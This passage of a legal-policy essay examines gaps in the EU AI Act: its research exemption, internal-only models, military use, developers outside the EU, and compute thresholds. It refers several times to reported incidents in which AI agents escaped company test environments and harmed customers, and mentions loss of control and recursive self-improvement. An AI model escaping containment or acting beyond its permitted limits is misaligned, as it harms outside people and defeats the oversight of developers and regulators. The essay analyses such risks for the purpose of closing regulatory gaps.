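Bloomberg's sources argued instead that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this view, a company breaks the law by assessing the danger badly, and the escape is only evidence that it did. This argument has a better basis in the text, because Article 55 expressly covers systemic risks that stem from a model's development.

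Its weakness is that Article 55 binds only providers, and a company becomes the provider of a model by placing it on the EU market. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models in the EU, but their lawyers could argue that the model that escaped was not on sale there at the time. If the company released it later, the Commission could reply that the release made the company answerable for how it had developed the model. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, similarly says in The New Indian Express that developers must have addressed safety risks by the time a model reaches the market.

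The table compares the three readings in cases where a company tests a powerful model with careless containment.

| Case | Testing is exempt | An escape triggers the Act | Release triggers a duty covering development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing escapes, and the company never releases the model in the EU | No breach | No breach | No breach |
| Nothing escapes, and the company later releases the model in the EU | No breach | No breach | Possible breach from release |
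| An agent harms EU customers, and the company never releases the model there | No breach | Possible breach | No breach |
| An agent harms EU customers, and the company later releases the model there | No breach | Possible breach | Possible breach from release |
| An agent harms only people elsewhere, and the company never releases the model in the EU | No breach | No breach | No breach |

There is no dispute if the model was already on sale, because the exclusion covers only what happens before release. Euronews reports that the incidents happened before the models reached the EU market. The companies' replies should show whether that was true of every model involved, including the two that Anthropic named besides its internal model.

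#### What a duty not to harm would exempt

A chemist who makes a poison in a well-sealed laboratory exposes her neighbours to almost no risk. A duty not to harm gives nobody a reason to stop her, and freedom of science is a good reason to leave her alone, but she owes it to her neighbours to check the seals. The duty would therefore support an exemption for research that a company contains properly. Article 2, read literally, exempts research however bad the containment is. The duty does not justify that, because it makes no difference to a Hugging Face customer whether the agents came from a product or a test.

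Other laws still apply. Pandit points to EU rules on cybersecurity and data protection, and Bot Mutiny reports that a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Such a lawsuit may make companies more careful, but it doesn't let a regulator inspect a test environment before the next test.

### Models that stay inside the company

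A developer can use a model for months without selling it, for example to write code or help design its successor. If each model helps build a more capable one, development could keep accelerating, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. A fault that a model introduced into its successor could spread before anyone outside the company had seen either model. According to the European Commission, the scientific panel discussed recursive self-improvement at its October meeting, along with loss of control and how well people can monitor models.

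The exception for purely internal processes doesn't cover models with systemic risk, so the law seems to reach the models that matter most here. But the exception appears only in the recitals, which help courts interpret a law but can't create duties by themselves. The articles give less support for this reading, because a company's own use of a system can count as putting it into service only if the use is "in the Union".

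Suppose a company in California finishes a model in January and uses it until October to write most of the code for a second model. It then sells the second model in the EU and continues to use the first only internally. Once the second model is on sale, the European Commission can ask how the company developed it. But in March, the Commission would have had little basis for asking about the first model, because nobody in the EU was using it. If the same engineers had worked in Dublin, the Commission could have argued that the company had already put the first model into service.

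A model can put outsiders at risk even if nobody has bought it, for example if it can reach the internet or shapes a product millions of people will use. The usual reason for exempting internal use is that it affects nobody else. Under a duty not to harm, this justifies an exemption only where it is true, as with a model that sorts a company's invoices.

The company in California would have stronger duties if it signed the Code of Practice, because signatories must judge the risks acceptable before they continue developing or using a model. But signing is voluntary, and the Code can't extend the Commission's legal powers over signatories.

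### Armies and security services

Article 2 also excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion covers private contractors as well as ministries. The main reasons given in the recitals are that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that international law is a more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force.

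The word "exclusively" narrows the gap, since the Act still covers a system that both an army and a hospital use. The exclusion also refers to systems rather than general-purpose models, so a company that sells a model to businesses in the EU keeps its duties for that model even if an army also builds on it, though the Act doesn't cover what the army builds.

The first reason is about who may make the rules, not what armies or their suppliers owe people. The second is partly right. Most people think that soldiers may sometimes kill enemy fighters, so a law that required every system to avoid serious harm would make little sense for a missile. But an engineered pathogen, or a command system that nobody can switch off, would endanger civilians on every side, so a duty not to harm would still cover those risks when a defence ministry funds the work.

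International law fills only part of the gap. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined it to check whether using a new weapon would break international law. Each state does its own check and need not publish the result. The requirement covers only weapons and methods of warfare, but an army could gradually lose control of its decisions through systems that are neither, such as software for logistics or intelligence.

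The EU could narrow the exemption by leaving weapons to international law while member states agree to apply something like Article 55 to the most capable models their armies commission. Bajgar and Horenovsky's proposed convention wouldn't cover those models, since it also leaves out military systems.

### Developers outside the EU market

The Act treats a Californian company like a French one if both place models on the EU market. It doesn't apply to a model that its developer offers only outside the EU, although a pathogen someone made using that model could reach Europe within days. Article 2 does cover foreign AI systems whose output people use in the EU, but a company hit by an AI-assisted cyberattack isn't using the output of the attacker's system in any ordinary sense.

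The justification is that a legislature's authority is limited. Europeans can't vote in American elections, and Americans could fairly object to obeying European rules on research they carry out at home. But in *Intel v Commission* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that EU competition law can cover conduct abroad that has foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the EU. The Commission official's view of escaped agents resembles this rule. Article 2 contains no such rule for general-purpose models, but EU legislators could add one.

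A developer outside the EU has the same duty not to harm people in Lisbon as it has not to harm its own neighbours, but it doesn't follow that the EU is entitled to enforce that duty everywhere. Even if it were, the Commission would have little leverage over a company that sold nothing in Europe, because its most effective threat is to bar a company from the European market.

Politics can also limit enforcement against companies that do sell in Europe. After US export control orders, it took the EU months to test Anthropic's Mythos model, and an EU official admitted to The New Indian Express that this could happen again. White reports that members of the European Parliament questioned Anthropic in July about American control over access to such models. The EU official also conceded that the EU might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because Europe depends on their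 technology.

An international agreement would be a more complete answer. According to Uuk, Virkkunen told the Financial Times that the EU was pursuing one through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. An open letter from several civil society groups urged EU leaders to support Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI. Until something like this exists, regulating developers' access to the EU market will not protect people in the EU from every danger.

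### Capable models below the computing threshold

A model can also be dangerous if its training took fewer than the threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

One reason is that a small model can learn from a large one. Suppose a company has a model with 500 billion parameters, trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations. It uses this "teacher" to write a trillion tokens of expert material for a "student" with 20 billion parameters. Generating text takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, so the material takes 2 × 5 × 10¹¹ × 10¹² = 10²⁴ operations. If the student trains on ten trillion tokens in all, its training takes 6 × 2 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁴. The recitals include the generation of training data as well as the training itself, so the total is 2.2 × 10²⁴, less than a quarter of the threshold. Unless the teacher's own training also counts, the presumption does not apply to the student, though it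 may have much of the teacher's skill in the subject that makes the teacher dangerous.

Training methods also improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that took 4 × 10²⁵ operations in 2026 would take 5 × 10²⁴ in 2029, half the threshold. The threshold also does not count computing power used after training, although a developer can often get better answers from a finished model by letting it compute more on each question.

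The Commission can still designate such a model, with or without an alert from the scientific panel, but someone has to find it first, and the companies hold most of the relevant information. The open letter points out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, including those about computing power, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify them. Without that capacity, a company could stay out of the top tier by miscounting its operations.

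Lowering the threshold would catch more of these models, but it would also burden more developers whose models are harmless. Nor would it fix the definition of the tier, which depends on how a model compares with the most advanced ones and not on how dangerous it is. A model that can help a novice make a pathogen in 2026 may be far behind the most advanced models by 2029, but its help will be just as useful to the novice unless defences against pathogens have improved. The fixed threshold keeps that model in the tier for now if its training exceeded 10²⁵ operations. But if the Commission raised the threshold to keep up with the most advanced models, older models could stop being presumed to belong in the tier while remaining just as dangerous.

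A duty not to harm applies however much computing power went into a model. The best reason for the threshold is practical, because it lets small companies know in advance that they are unlikely to face the heaviest duties. Laws often use proxies like this, including speed limits, but a driver who stays below the limit can still commit an offence by driving dangerously. By contrast, a developer whose small model turns out to help novices make pathogens has no duty under Article 55 to reduce that risk unless the model meets the definition of systemic risk, and the Commission may never have heard of the model.
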